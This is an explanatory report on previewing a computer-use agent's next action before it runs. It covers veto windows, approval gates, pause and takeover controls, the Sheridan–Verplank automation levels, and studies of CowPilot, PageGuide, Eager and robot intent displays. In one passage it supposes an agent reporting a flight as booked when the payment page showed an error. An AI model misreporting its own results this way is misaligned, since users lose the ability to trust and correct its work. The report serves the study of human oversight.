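# Previewing a computer-use agent's next action before it executes

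## How a computer-use agent acts and what a preview adds

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. Automating a graphical interface is a much older practice. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, trace it to software testing and office automation, where engineers wrote scripts for fixed workflows and had to revise them whenever a layout changed. An agent that runs on a large language model needs no such script. The user states a request in ordinary words, and the model works out from the screen which control to use next.

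A person can follow the agent through a live view, a continuously updated picture of the screen it is working on. But a click usually shows up there only after it has happened. A next-action preview is an on-screen mark or message that shows what the agent is about to do. Some previews also delay the action to give the person a chance to object.

For example, an agent is buying an airline ticket for a user who told it to book one particular flight and add no extras. The checkout page has a phone field labelled "optional", a box for paid travel insurance that the airline's site has already ticked, and a "Continue" button. The agent is about to enter the user's phone number and click "Continue". Neither action is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, since the number is correct and the button does lead to the ticket. But the user may not want the airline to have the number, and the click will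 accept insurance that the user ruled out.

### One step of the loop

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a policy, π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c), a rule for choosing the next action a_t given four inputs. The goal g is to book the flight. The constraints c are the limits the user set, here "no extras". The observation o_t is what the agent can perceive of the software at step t, and h_t is the internal state carried over from earlier steps, such as having already filled in the passenger's name. The agent applies this rule at every step, so a booking of thirty clicks and entries takes about thirty passes.

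Each pass starts with an observation, which for many agents is a screenshot. Others receive the structure of the page, either as the DOM (the browser's tree of page elements) or as an accessibility tree (the description of controls that software supplies to screen readers), and some systems combine the two. At the checkout, the page structure identifies the insurance box as an element of a known type and records whether it is ticked. In a screenshot, the tick is a few dark pixels in a small square, and Chen and colleagues list small targets, scale and visual theme among the difficulties of working from screenshots. If the box is below the visible part of the page, the screenshot does not show it at all.

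The agent also acts on a screen it observed a moment earlier, and that screen may have changed since. Chen and colleagues describe software as only weakly synchronised with the agent, with windows that change on their own and permission prompts that can appear after the agent has formed its plan.

The model then uses the observation and the goal to describe a step, such as "enter the phone number" or "click Continue". People in the field call this reasoning, and many agents generate it as text. A computer can't carry out the description directly, so grounding turns it into a screen element or coordinate, such as the button with a certain identifier or the point 640 pixels across and 912 down. An agent with the page structure can refer to the element itself. An agent with only a screenshot has to estimate the point, and a small error puts the click on whatever is next to the target. The model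 may correctly reason that it should untick the insurance box and still click the line of text beside it.

Once the step has a target, the software around the model sends a mouse or keyboard event to the browser or operating system, which handles it much as it would handle a person's input. The page responds, the agent takes a new observation, and the loop starts again. The agent cannot tell whether the click had the intended effect until it takes that observation.

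Chen and colleagues note that current agents increasingly mix clicks with browser commands, shell commands and code, each of which may combine many small interface steps into one. When a command touches no button, a preview has no button to mark and has to describe the command in words. Chen and colleagues also warn against judging an action's risk by its type. A shell command usually has more direct authority over files and networks, but a click is also high-risk if it confirms something destructive, and even a single checkbox can have large consequences.

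### Where the interval goes

A person who watches a colleague use a computer gets some notice of a click, because the pointer crosses the screen, slows down and hovers. An agent that issues "click at this point" may give no such notice, because the pointer can jump and press in what looks like one event. In a plain live view, the viewer sees the checkout page and then the payment page, with nothing in between to show that the agent was about to click "Continue". Typing, unlike a click, gives the viewer a little notice if the agent enters characters one at a time. The viewer can see half a phone number before the agent finishes it, and the number can usually be deleted before the form is submitted.

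The agent's software has information about the next step before the viewer does. It has a description of the step after reasoning, and the target after grounding. A preview shows one or both on the screen before the action is dispatched. A message such as "Next: click Continue" can appear as soon as the description exists, but it reports an intention and would read the same if grounding then picked the wrong button. A mark drawn around the target can appear only after grounding, and it shows where the click will land.

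The preview is of little use if dispatch follows at once. Hence the dwell time, the interval between the appearance of the preview and the execution of the action. Suppose the mark appears at time t and the dwell time is d. The click goes out at t + d. The viewer does not get all of d, however. If the agent runs on a remote machine, the picture takes some time v to arrive, and a command to stop takes some time s to travel back. What remains for noticing the mark, judging it and reacting is

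d − v − s.

A generous-looking dwell time can therefore shrink to very little over a slow connection, even before human reaction time enters the sum.

The delay can also cause the agent to act on outdated information. Chen and colleagues point out that low-level input depends on stable timing, and that a short delay can cause a time-of-check/time-of-use failure, in which software checks a condition, the condition changes, and the software acts on the old result. While a click is held for the viewer, a button may move or a dialogue box may open. A careful design would check the target again just before the click.

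### What happens if the viewer does nothing

A preview needs a rule for whether the agent proceeds when the viewer does not respond, since the viewer may be looking at another window or may see the mark and have no opinion. Two such rules are in common use.

Under a veto window, the previewed action runs when the dwell time ends unless the user stops it. At the checkout, the mark stays on "Continue" for a few seconds, and if the user is away from the screen, the agent clicks it and buys the insurance.

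Under an approval gate, the previewed action waits until the person approves it. If the person doesn't respond, the action doesn't run, so a flight would stay unbooked. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, provides a ready-made gate, described in its *Human in the Loop* documentation. The agent stops before it calls a tool. If the tool is on an allowed or trusted list, the call goes through at once. Otherwise the agent asks a person, and a refusal cancels the call.

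A gate with a time limit still differs from a veto window, in which the agent goes ahead when time runs out. Temporal, whose software runs long multi-step processes, documents an agent that waits for human approval of risky actions and can limit the wait. If the limit expires, the agent cancels the action. Both designs can show the same mark and countdown, so a viewer who does not know the rule cannot tell from the screen what will happen if they do nothing.

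Two further controls can be used with either rule. A pause stops the agent before its next action while leaving the task open. In a takeover, the person operates the screen in the agent's place, for example to untick the insurance option, and may then hand control back. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls such arrangements trading of control, in which the human and the computer take turns being responsible for a function. In shared control, both work on the function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds some torque to a driver's steering. If the user can pause the agent but not take over, they can prevent the click on "Continue" but cannot fix the problem on the page that makes the click a mistake, unless the agent also accepts a correction in words.

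### The ten-level scale

The distinction between waiting for approval and waiting for a veto is almost fifty years old. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous machine for such work, and they offered the levels as a way to get some of the benefits without full autonomy.

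Most later writers quote a condensed list, usually citing Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* cites their table under the title "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". The middle levels cover the designs that matter for previews. The wording below is from the 2000 version as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has the same text for levels 5 and 6.

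| Level | The computer ... | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "suggests one alternative" | The agent marks "Continue"; the user clicks it |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Approval gate: the agent clicks once the user says yes |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Veto window: the agent clicks when the dwell time ends, unless the user stops it |
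| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | Plain live view: the agent clicks, and the user sees the next page |

A plain live view thus sits at about level 7 if somebody is watching. If the user only opens the view occasionally, it is closer to level 8, where the computer reports on request. Adding a preview moves the click down to level 6 if it goes ahead unless the user vetoes it, or to level 5 if it waits for the user's approval. Level 6 gets closer to level 7 as the dwell time shrinks, because the user has less time to veto the click.

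The wording of level 6 has changed in how much time it gives a person to stop the computer's action. In the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, the computer selects the action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". By 1992, in the version that Inagaki takes from a later work by Sheridan, the human has only "a restricted time to veto", and the 2000 list keeps that change. The 1978 wording requires sufficient time, while any window satisfies the later wording, even a mark that flashes for a fifth of a second. A product that says it gives users the chance to veto each action may therefore meet the 2000 wording but fall well short of the original.

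Two of Johnson and colleagues' criticisms of the scale bear directly on previews. Level 6 assumes that the human monitors the computer while it works, although the condensed list leaves this out. It also requires a stop function, which is missing from the 1978 list of functions (request options, get options, select action, approve action, start action, tell). A pause control supplies that function, but someone still has to be there to press it.

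They also object more broadly to the word "level", which suggests that each higher level gives the machine more independence. They doubt that the levels come in that order. The title of the 1978 table limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues argue that later researchers stretched it to whole activities. In its narrow sense, the scale suits a next-action preview rather well, since one click is about as elemental as a step can be. It is much less useful for describing an agent that books an entire trip, which may scroll freely, wait a few seconds before clicking "Continue" and ask before it pays. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

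*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* goes further and calls the one-dimensional list "mind-limiting" because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. The paper puts the two on separate axes and recommends designs that are high on both. Previews are an attempt to do this, since the agent does all the clicking but the person can still stop it.

How much control this leaves the person depends on what they can see. Inagaki describes a refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who divide an automated task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. A next-action preview brings the person in between the decision and its implementation, after the agent has finished the first three stages alone. The user at the checkout sees a mark on "Continue" but can't tell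 from it whether the agent registered the tick in the insurance box.

Levels 5 and 6 also differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. Inagaki's example of level 4 is the aircraft collision-avoidance system that calls out "climb, climb, climb" and leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots, who are supposed to begin it within five seconds. The system cannot move the aircraft itself, so if the pilots do nothing, the aircraft does not climb, which may be the worst possible outcome. A missed click on a travel site is less serious, though a fare can expire while an agent waits. Whether an agent should proceed or stop when no one responds depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm.

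Designers and researchers disagree about how to use the time before a click. Some would let the marked action run unless the viewer stops it, some would hold it until the viewer approves, and others would direct human attention to something other than the single step, such as the agent's plan or permissions. The disagreement is largely about whether viewers have time to react, whether they recognise a wrong action when they see it marked, and whether the marked action is the one that runs.

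## How previews, step pacing and pause controls are built

A veto window and an approval gate need almost the same software. In both, a program catches the agent's action after grounding and before dispatch, shows it to the person and holds it for a time. For a veto window, the steps are these:

1. Receive the proposed action: its type, its target and any text to enter.
2. Resolve the target to an element or a point on the current screen. If the target is out of view, scroll to it.
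3. Draw the mark and start a timer set to the dwell time.
4. While the timer runs, listen for the person. If they pause, stop the timer and keep the action on hold. If they reject, discard the action and tell the model that they refused it.
5. If the timer runs out, dispatch the action.
6. Clear the mark, then take the next observation.

For an approval gate, step 5 waits for the person to approve the action instead of waiting for the timer. Some designs have a "Next" button that lets the person set the pace of every step.

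If the mark is still there when the agent takes its next screenshot, the model receives an image with an outline that is not part of the page. A mark drawn inside the page can also block the click, because the browser delivers a click to whatever is on top, so developers set the mark to ignore mouse events or remove it just before dispatch. The scroll in step 2 changes the page before the person has agreed to anything, though it usually does no harm. Careful developers also have the program check, just before step 5, that the target has not moved.

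If the agent runs on a remote machine, the software can draw the mark over the picture in the live view instead of in the page. It then has to scale the mark's position to fit the view. A button 640 pixels from the left of a remote screen 1,280 pixels wide appears at 320 in a view half that width, so an unscaled mark points at the wrong control.

### Marks for different actions

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension in which a person and an agent work on the same web page. The agent has nine actions, and only three of them (click, hover and type) target an element that a preview could outline. The other six are scrolling, opening an address, switching tabs and three ways of ending the task, and a preview has to describe most of these in words.

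| Action | What a preview can show | At the airline checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Click | An outline, a pulsing beacon or a cursor that travels to the target | An outline around "Continue" |
| Text entry | The field, with the proposed value in or beside it | The phone number, shown next to the empty field |
| Scroll | An arrow or a short message | "Scrolling down to the fare summary" |
| Navigation | The destination address | The address of the payment page |
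| Keyboard shortcut | The keys, their effect and the element that will receive them | "Press Enter: submits the passenger form" |

For a click, an outline shows exactly how far the target extends, which helps when small controls sit close together. A beacon is easier to notice but less exact. A moving cursor resembles what people see when they watch a colleague, but it counts as a preview only if the click waits for the cursor to arrive. If software animated the pointer after sending the click, the viewer would see the same movement. In *Preview, Accept or Discard?*, Berengueres (2025) tried a curved line from the cursor to the predicted target, which leads the eye from where the user is probably already looking. His participants all preferred curved lines to straight ones, but he could not explain why.

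When an agent enters text, either the field or the value can be wrong, so the preview should show both. If the software previews the value by typing it into the field, the page receives it immediately. Some pages save a form as the user fills it in, so the airline might have the phone number before the dwell time ends. A safer design draws the value over or next to the field and types it only after the dwell time. It should also hide passwords and card numbers from anyone else who can see the live view.

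Keyboard shortcuts are the hardest actions to preview because their effect depends on which element has focus. Pressing Enter may submit a form, open a link or add a line to a text box, and a message that reads only "Press Enter" doesn't show which. The preview should also mark the focused element.

The interface should also preview the action that ends the task. If the agent reports a flight as booked when the payment page has shown an error, the user may not check again until the fare is no longer available. In CowPilot, the agent marks the task as a success or failure at the end, and the user can overrule it.

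### Page elements and coordinates

The preview's mark can only be as good as the software's information about the target, and an interface element provides more information than a screen coordinate.

The advantage of identifying a click by its element rather than its screen location was already familiar from office macros. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) describes macro programs that recorded a click as a screen location and failed if someone moved the icon. Cypher's own tool received the name of the button the user had clicked, "Phone", where a macro recorder would have had only the location (28,142).

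PageGuide (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension that shows people how to do things on a web page, works in a similar way. It numbers every visible element that contains text or accepts input, and records the element's text, type and position. The model outputs an element's number, and the extension looks up the position and draws a mark there. If the page scrolls, the extension can move the mark with the element.

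If the software has only a coordinate, it can draw a circle or crosshair there, but it can't outline or name the target. If the page scrolls during the dwell time, the circle stays in place and ends up around something else. In a browser, the software can look up the element at that point and outline it instead. If a click meant for the insurance box is about to land on the text beside it, an outline around that text makes the error obvious, whereas a circle near the box might look right. This method doesn't work where the page has no separate elements, as with a remote desktop or drawing canvas, which the browser receives as one large picture.

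Screen-reader users need a spoken or braille message, because an outline or beacon doesn't help them. The message needs to include the action, the control's name and type, and any value, as in "About to click Continue, button". Web pages can provide this through a live region, an area whose changes a screen reader announces automatically. An agent that uses the page structure already has the control's name and type, but a coordinate-based agent has to look them up first.

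A spoken preview also takes a few seconds to hear and may have to wait behind another announcement, and the page has no reliable way to tell when the screen reader has finished. Much of a five-second veto window may pass before the user hears which button the agent is about to click. An approval gate avoids this problem, as does a dwell time that the user can lengthen. The pause control also needs a keyboard command that works anywhere on the page, because the agent's clicks can move the keyboard focus.

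### From Eager to MIWA

Eager, the earliest of these designs, showed a preview before automating anything. It ran with HyperCard, Apple's program for building stacks of linked cards, and detected repeated actions. If a user copied the subject line of one message into a list, then did the same with the next message, Eager inferred a loop. It then displayed an icon and highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would choose next.

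The user then kept working by hand. If they chose the green item, Eager treated that as confirmation. If they chose anything else, it revised its program. Once satisfied, they could click the icon and Eager would finish the job. Cypher called this technique anticipation. It had no dwell time and did not interrupt users, who could ignore the green marks without penalty.

Cypher tested Eager on seven people who had not been told about it. Each did three repetitive tasks in HyperCard. They did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, three did several more steps by hand first, and one never clicked it. So half of the six people who handed over the task did so without following the green marks.

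All seven participants were uncomfortable when Eager took over. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of any stack before altering it and added a stepping mode that paused before each action for the user's confirmation. Eager already had a preview, and the stepping mode added what this report calls an approval gate. The study was small and the paper does not test the changes, but the results suggest that correct predictions alone did not make people comfortable with automation.

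Cypher also found a limit that applies to any preview of a single action. Green highlighting showed which item came next but not where the loop would stop. He wrote that a user who expected Eager to delete the documents in one folder would be shocked to see it delete everything on the disk. Each deletion would have looked right when highlighted. Eager therefore stopped at the end of the first structure it was working through.

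CoScripter (2008), earlier called Koala, brought this kind of automation to the web. *MIWA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as recording a person's actions as a script in something close to ordinary English. Anyone could read the next line before running it, so the script itself was a kind of preview. But CoScripter translated actions one at a time, could not express loops, and relied on rules of thumb to interpret its scripts. Tessa Lau, writing about lessons from deploying such tools, reported that it often failed midway, leaving users confused and with no choice but to start again.

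*WebRobot* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that previews actions between the user's demonstration and full automation, in a stage called authorization. In one example, a user wants the address and phone number of every Subway restaurant near a list of postcodes. She enters the first postcode, clicks the search button and copies the details of two restaurants. After these six actions, WebRobot has a program that reproduces them and predicts a seventh. It displays the predicted action on the page, and she accepts or rejects it. If several programs fit the demonstration, WebRobot can show several possible next actions and let her choose.

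After a couple of correct predictions, WebRobot takes over and copies the rest of the page. It stops at the "next page" button, which the user has not yet demonstrated clicking. She clicks it and copies a few more entries, and the program expands to cover more pages and eventually more postcodes. She can interrupt at any point and go back to demonstrating.

The design requires the person's attention early, when the program is most likely to be wrong, and not afterward. This suits a repetitive task, since the hundredth restaurant is much like the third. It suits the flight booking less well because the steps differ, so a user who approves the first three clicks can infer little about the tenth.

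MIWA generates programs with WebRobot's method and explains them as a list of steps in plain language, such as "Click NEXT PAGE". When the user hovers over a name in the list, MIWA highlights the matching elements on the page. Users can also press a button to run the program one statement at a time, and MIWA highlights the elements involved after each statement.

A step's highlight appears after the statement has run, so it helps the user check the result but not prevent it. This is fine for copying text, since a wrong copy leaves the website unchanged and the user can undo the step. On an order page, the highlight would appear too late to prevent a mistake. Users can see the target in advance by hovering over the description, but only if they think to do it.

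Chen and colleagues compared MIWA with Rousillon, an earlier web-automation tool, in a study of 24 computer science students. Participants averaged 3 minutes 58 seconds per task with MIWA and 8 minutes 44 seconds with Rousillon, and they were more confident in the scripts they made with MIWA. MIWA also had better error alerts and easier editing, so the study does not isolate the effect of stepping or highlighting.

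### CowPilot and PageGuide

CowPilot applies the veto window to an agent built on a large language model. The agent highlights the target of its next action and briefly explains its reasoning. CowPilot waits at most five seconds, then executes the action unless the person objects. The person can pause or reject the action, take over the page, and press "resume" to hand it back, as often as they like. Ou and colleagues chose this design so people could catch errors without approving every step.

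Handing control back to the agent is more complicated. After the user rejects an action, CowPilot records what they do through listeners attached to the page's buttons, fields and menus. This record includes every element the pointer passed over, so a second call to a language model converts it into the same kinds of clicks and entries that the agent uses. When the user resumes the agent, it reads those steps as part of its own history. At the checkout, that history would show that the user had unticked the insurance box, so the agent would have less reason to tick it again. But the agent relies on the model's summary of what the user did, which could be wrong.

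Three of the paper's authors acted as users on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites. With GPT-4o as the agent, they intervened an average of 0.73 times per task and took 1.1 of the 7.5 steps themselves. Users and agent together completed 95% of the tasks, compared with 48% for the agent alone and 89% for people working without it. The authors knew the system well and had agreed to watch it, so the result is better evidence of whether the controls work than of how ordinary users would fare.

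PageGuide's "Guide" mode plans a task, such as changing a password, and shows one step at a time for the person to carry out. A pulsing beacon marks the target, a tooltip next to it gives the instruction, and a side panel describes what should happen next, such as the account settings opening. The person performs the step and presses "Next". PageGuide then reads the page again and, if the result differs from the predicted one, replans the remaining steps. A "Stop" button ends the session.

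Leaving the click to the user is the safest arrangement in one respect, since the page doesn't change if they don't respond. But the hint about the next page is the model's prediction, which can be wrong. If PageGuide points at "Continue" and predicts a payment page, but the button also adds insurance, the user may still buy the insurance by clicking.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PageGuide with 94 students, who had three minutes for each task. In Guide mode, 53% reached the correct final page, compared with 23% of those who browsed without help. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 7.7% and does not explain the discrepancy. Because the comparison was with unaided browsing, the study shows that a marked target helps people find their way, but not whether they would notice a wrong mark or how they would have done with an agent that clicked for them. Nguyen and colleagues also concede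 that confirming each step slows down people who already know the procedure.

The extension's "Hide" mode, which removes unwanted content from a page, puts everything it proposes to hide in one list, with a reason for each item and a button that jumps to it on the page. The person unticks any mistakes and confirms the rest together. One such check can replace dozens of separate previews, provided the software can work out all the actions in advance. That is possible for a page of advertisements but usually not for a booking, where each page depends on the one before.

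### Preview, Accept or Discard

Berengueres built his design for people with repetitive strain injuries, who might prefer pressing keys to moving a mouse. Holding down Z and X together marks the software's best guess at the button the user wants. Pressing the space bar moves to the next guess. Releasing both keys together clicks the marked button, while releasing one clearly before the other discards the suggestion.

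By default, releasing the two keys within 170 milliseconds of each other counts as a simultaneous release, and a longer gap counts as a staggered one. The user doesn't have to judge the suggestion in that time, because the preview stays for as long as they hold the keys. The risk is therefore that they mistime the release. Two participants said that the discard gesture took time to master and that they struggled to release both keys together. The prototype had no additional filter against accidental clicks. A user with tremor might find the gesture harder still.

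Berengueres first tried the design on a mock email program, with 13 people using the new keys and 8 using a trackpad. The key users made no physical clicks, and each accepted suggestion saved about 600 pixels of pointer movement. He found no clear difference in speed and reported few errors. However, he had scripted the predictions so that the first suggestion was always correct. The test therefore shows that people could learn the gestures, but not whether they would reject a bad suggestion. His conclusion that users kept their sense of control is also based on these perfect predictions.

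A second test, with 26 people, examined imperfect rankings. The correct target was always among the first three suggestions, but its position varied. The test used a standard pointing task and measured throughput in bits per second, which combines speed with the difficulty of hitting the target.

| Method | Mean throughput (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| Suggestions, first one correct 95% of the time | 4.8 |
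| Trackpad | 4.2 |
| Suggestions, first one correct a third of the time | 2.7 |

Good predictions were slightly faster than the trackpad, and poor ones were much slower. Berengueres attributes this to the effort of checking a suggestion, which can equal the effort of pointing. Computer-use agents are somewhat different because their users want to avoid the work altogether, but checking a preview still means finding the mark, reading it and comparing it with what they wanted.

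### What a pause can stop

The effect of a pause depends on when the user presses the button. If the model is still reasoning, the software can cancel the request or let it finish and hold the result, and nothing on the page changes either way. If the model has returned several actions at once, the software has to hold the whole queue, or the agent will make a few more clicks after the pause.

Pausing during the dwell time stops the timer and holds the action. Resuming is harder to handle. If the person has changed nothing, the agent could show the same preview and restart the timer. If they have unticked a box or opened another page, the held action may no longer make sense, and the agent should look at the screen again and choose a new one. CowPilot generates a new action from the updated history when it resumes.

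To pause partway through typing, the software must check for a pause between characters. It may then stop with, for example, five digits of a phone number in the field. If it later types the number from the beginning, the field will contain those five digits followed by the full number, so the agent should read or clear the field before it continues. Software that pastes the full value at once can't be paused partway, so the person has to stop it before it pastes. If the page sends each keystroke to its server, the server may already have the five digits even if the agent clears the field.

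Once the agent's software has sent a click to the browser, a pause only prevents the next action. The page's own code has begun to respond, perhaps by sending an order to the airline, and the agent cannot control that code or the airline's server. Closing the page might hide the confirmation from the user, but it would not necessarily cancel the order. Eager could restore a HyperCard stack because it had saved a copy first, but an agent cannot save a copy of an airline's booking system.

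Some pauses will arrive just as the timer ends, especially over a slow connection, and the user will assume they pressed the button in time. The interface should therefore show a message such as "Paused before clicking Continue" or "Paused after clicking Continue". If the click went through, the user may need to cancel a booking, so they need to find out quickly.

### Commercial agents

Nguyen and colleagues write that several commercial products, including OpenAI Operator, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Browser Use, Dia and ChatGPT Atlas, act for the user and return a final result while their intermediate decisions remain opaque. The paper's three opening examples support a narrower claim, because none shows an agent clicking without notice. In the first, Atlas explained how to move the price scale on a chart but did not highlight the settings icon the user needed. In the second, it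 answered a factual question correctly without highlighting the evidence. In the third, Gemini's agent could not hide negative comments on a social network. The paper also comes from the makers of an alternative to these products.

The CowPilot paper compares CowPilot with six other research systems and benchmarks for web agents. Ou and colleagues credit three of the six with some interaction between person and agent, but only CowPilot with letting both act during the same task. The comparison table has no category for whether a system marks its next target, so it does not show which systems do.

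Product names and feature lists are a poor guide to whether an agent previews its next action. A live view, a running commentary, a stop button and a takeover control are all useful, but a product can have all four without ever marking a target before the click. Commentary is particularly easy to misread, because "Clicking Continue" may appear before, during or after the click. On a page where nothing is at stake, such as a practice form, a user can check whether the mark appears on the target before the page changes, whether the agent then waits, and what it does if the user doesn't respond. Pressing pause while the mark is showing will reveal whether the control stops the marked action or only the one after it.

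## The case for showing the next action and letting it run unless stopped

CowPilot shows each action and runs it unless the user stops it, so that users can catch a wrong action without approving all the right ones. Marking the target on the page helps partly because it shows users where to look. If the agent is about to click "Continue", nearly everything the user needs to judge the click is on the page: the button, the ticked insurance box above it and the total price. An outline around the button draws the user's eyes to that part of the screen. With only a message in a side panel, users have to find the button themselves, and on a page with two "Continue" buttons they may find the wrong one.

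A mark also makes the user's job easier, because they only have to decide whether the proposed step is right. In a plain live view, they have to guess from the agent's previous steps which of many possible steps it will take next.

When the agent is right, the user doesn't have to do anything. A booking of thirty actions requires thirty answers if the user must approve every step, but none with a veto window. The window still adds time. If every action waited the full five seconds that CowPilot allows, the booking would take two and a half minutes longer. The user also has to keep watching during that time to be able to veto an action.

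Few people have tested this argument on computer-use agents. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where researchers have long asked whether people work better with a machine when they can see what it will do next.

### How robots show what they will do

A robot's software usually plans a movement before the robot starts it, but people nearby cannot see the plan. An intent display is any signal that shows them where the robot will move or what it will do next. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on such displays, counted 172 signals, and sorted them into four types.

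| Type | Example from robotics | Equivalent for a computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | The planned path of an arm, drawn in a headset | An outline around the button it will click |
| Attention | A sound when the robot detects a possible collision | A chime when a preview appears |
| State | A coloured light that shows whether the robot is active | "Paused" or "Waiting for the page" |
| Instruction | A request to open a door | "Please log in, then resume" |

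Motion signals made up 54% of the total. Pascher and colleagues note that people busy with their own work often miss a motion signal unless they also get an attention signal. The same is presumably true of a user who has another window in front of the live view.

Pascher and colleagues also distinguish registered signals, which appear at the place they refer to, from unregistered ones, such as a text message, a flashing light or a spoken sentence. An outline around a "Continue" button is registered, and "Next: click Continue" in a side panel is not. People have to take an extra mental step to connect an unregistered signal to its target, and Pascher and colleagues conclude that it is generally better to put information close to the target. In one experiment they cite, people found the signal closest to the workspace, a light on the robot, more noticeable and less confusing than the others.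 However, they knew of no study that had directly compared registered with unregistered signals.

A robot can also signal its intentions through the way it moves. According to *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023), Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that an arm should sometimes take a longer or slower path if that lets people see what it is reaching for. Roboticists call motion legible when someone who does not know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement. Legible motion differs from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

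Predictability and legibility can conflict. Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up the left of two cups standing side by side. The predictable path is a straight line, but for the first half of that line the arm could be heading for either cup. A legible path swings out to the left early, which looks odd to someone who already knows the target but shows everyone else which cup the arm will pick up.

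A click has no path, so an agent cannot make its intention legible by changing how it moves. Moving the cursor slowly to its target comes closest, but outlining the target shows the intention more directly. Pascher and colleagues describe a robotics experiment by Che and colleagues that favours the direct approach. In it, a robot avoided collisions with people, and a vibrating bracelet conveyed the robot's intentions better, with less effort for the wearer, than legible motion alone.

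### Sharing a workspace

*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known experiment on showing a robot's path. The robot was a drone, which has no face or arms to gesture with. Wei (2019) describes the set-up in seminar slides of the same title. Sixty people had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as they could at workstations they shared with the drone. Whenever it came to their station, they had to move at least two metres away and wait for it to leave.

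Each participant wore a headset that could add images to their view of the room. There were five groups of equal size. The baseline group saw no added images and had to judge from the way the drone was facing. The other four each saw one of these displays:

- NavPoints drew lines to the drone's next destinations, with timers that showed when it would arrive and when it would leave.
- Arrow sent an arrowhead along the path ahead of the drone.
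- Gaze covered the drone with a large eye that looked towards its next destination.
- Utilities added a small radar showing where the drone was in relation to the wearer.

The groups with NavPoints, Arrow and Gaze worked significantly more efficiently than the baseline group, and NavPoints made the drone's intentions clearest. Wei lists no efficiency gain for the radar, and Pascher and colleagues add that some participants hardly needed it because they always faced the drone. These results fit the argument for previews, since the three successful displays showed where the drone was going and the radar showed its current position. However, the radar also differed from the other displays because it was at the edge of the view.

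In an interview republished in VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, Daniel Szafir, one of the researchers, gave a reason for putting the marks in the scene itself. People who use a map or text on a separate screen have to look back and forth between it and the robot. In an earlier experiment by his group, such shifts significantly increased how often people crashed a drone they were piloting. He expected the results to generalise to other robots and tasks but said this would need further work to prove. His team also dropped two designs after pilot tests. Virtual walls around the drone's future path cluttered the view as they appeared and disappeared, and a path drawn on the floor did not show the drone's height.

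The participants gained the ability to plan. A person who knows that the drone will arrive in ten seconds can finish threading a bead and step away in time. The participants didn't have to decide whether the drone should come.

Gu, Cosgun and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing Thru Walls*, tested a similar idea with a wheeled robot hidden around a corner. Eighteen people fetched objects from either side of a T-junction while the robot moved about. They wore headphones playing industrial noise so they could not hear it. In one condition they had no display, in another a headset showed a model of the robot in its actual position through the wall, and in a third the headset also showed an arrow from the robot to its destination. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a collision could happen at any time.

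| Display | Felt risk of collision | Time per object | Time within one metre of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 24.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Robot model | 2.8 | 25.6 s | 5.0 s |
| Robot model and arrow | 2.3 | 25.1 s | 6.0 s |

People felt safer with the displays but didn't work any faster. Gu and colleagues conclude that the displays improved both physical and perceived safety, but the study didn't measure collisions or near misses, and participants spent more time close to the robot when they had more information. The researchers suggest that people had become more comfortable with the robot, though participants may also have become less careful.

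Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order, starting with no display and ending with the arrow. Gu and colleagues did this to introduce one feature at a time, and they acknowledge that it could have affected the results. By the last trial, each participant had fetched ten objects from around that corner and had been able to learn that the robot slowed down and backed away from anyone in front of it. Their fear might have fallen over the three trials even if there had been no display.

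If we take the ratings at face value, most of the gain came from the robot model, which corresponds to a plain live view. The arrow, which corresponds to a preview, added about half a point and significantly reduced the perceived risk of collision. Twelve of the eighteen participants named the model as the most helpful feature, and one said the arrow was "too much".

### Handing things over and being touched

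Errors matter more when a robot takes something from a person's hand. *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which sixteen people handed a cube to a robot arm. An augmented-reality headset showed them a wireframe where the robot's software had located the cube and a faint gripper where the robot planned to grip it. The display was off in half of the conditions. In half, the researchers also shifted the software's estimate of the cube's position by about ten centimetres and rotated it by about ten degrees, to imitate a less reliable camera system. In those conditions, participants had to move the cube to wherever the gripper was going.

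Each participant completed three successful handovers in each of the four conditions, for a total of 48 per condition across all participants. The researchers also counted the failed attempts.

| | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate position | 4 failures | 4 failures |
| Shifted position | 10 failures | 4 failures |

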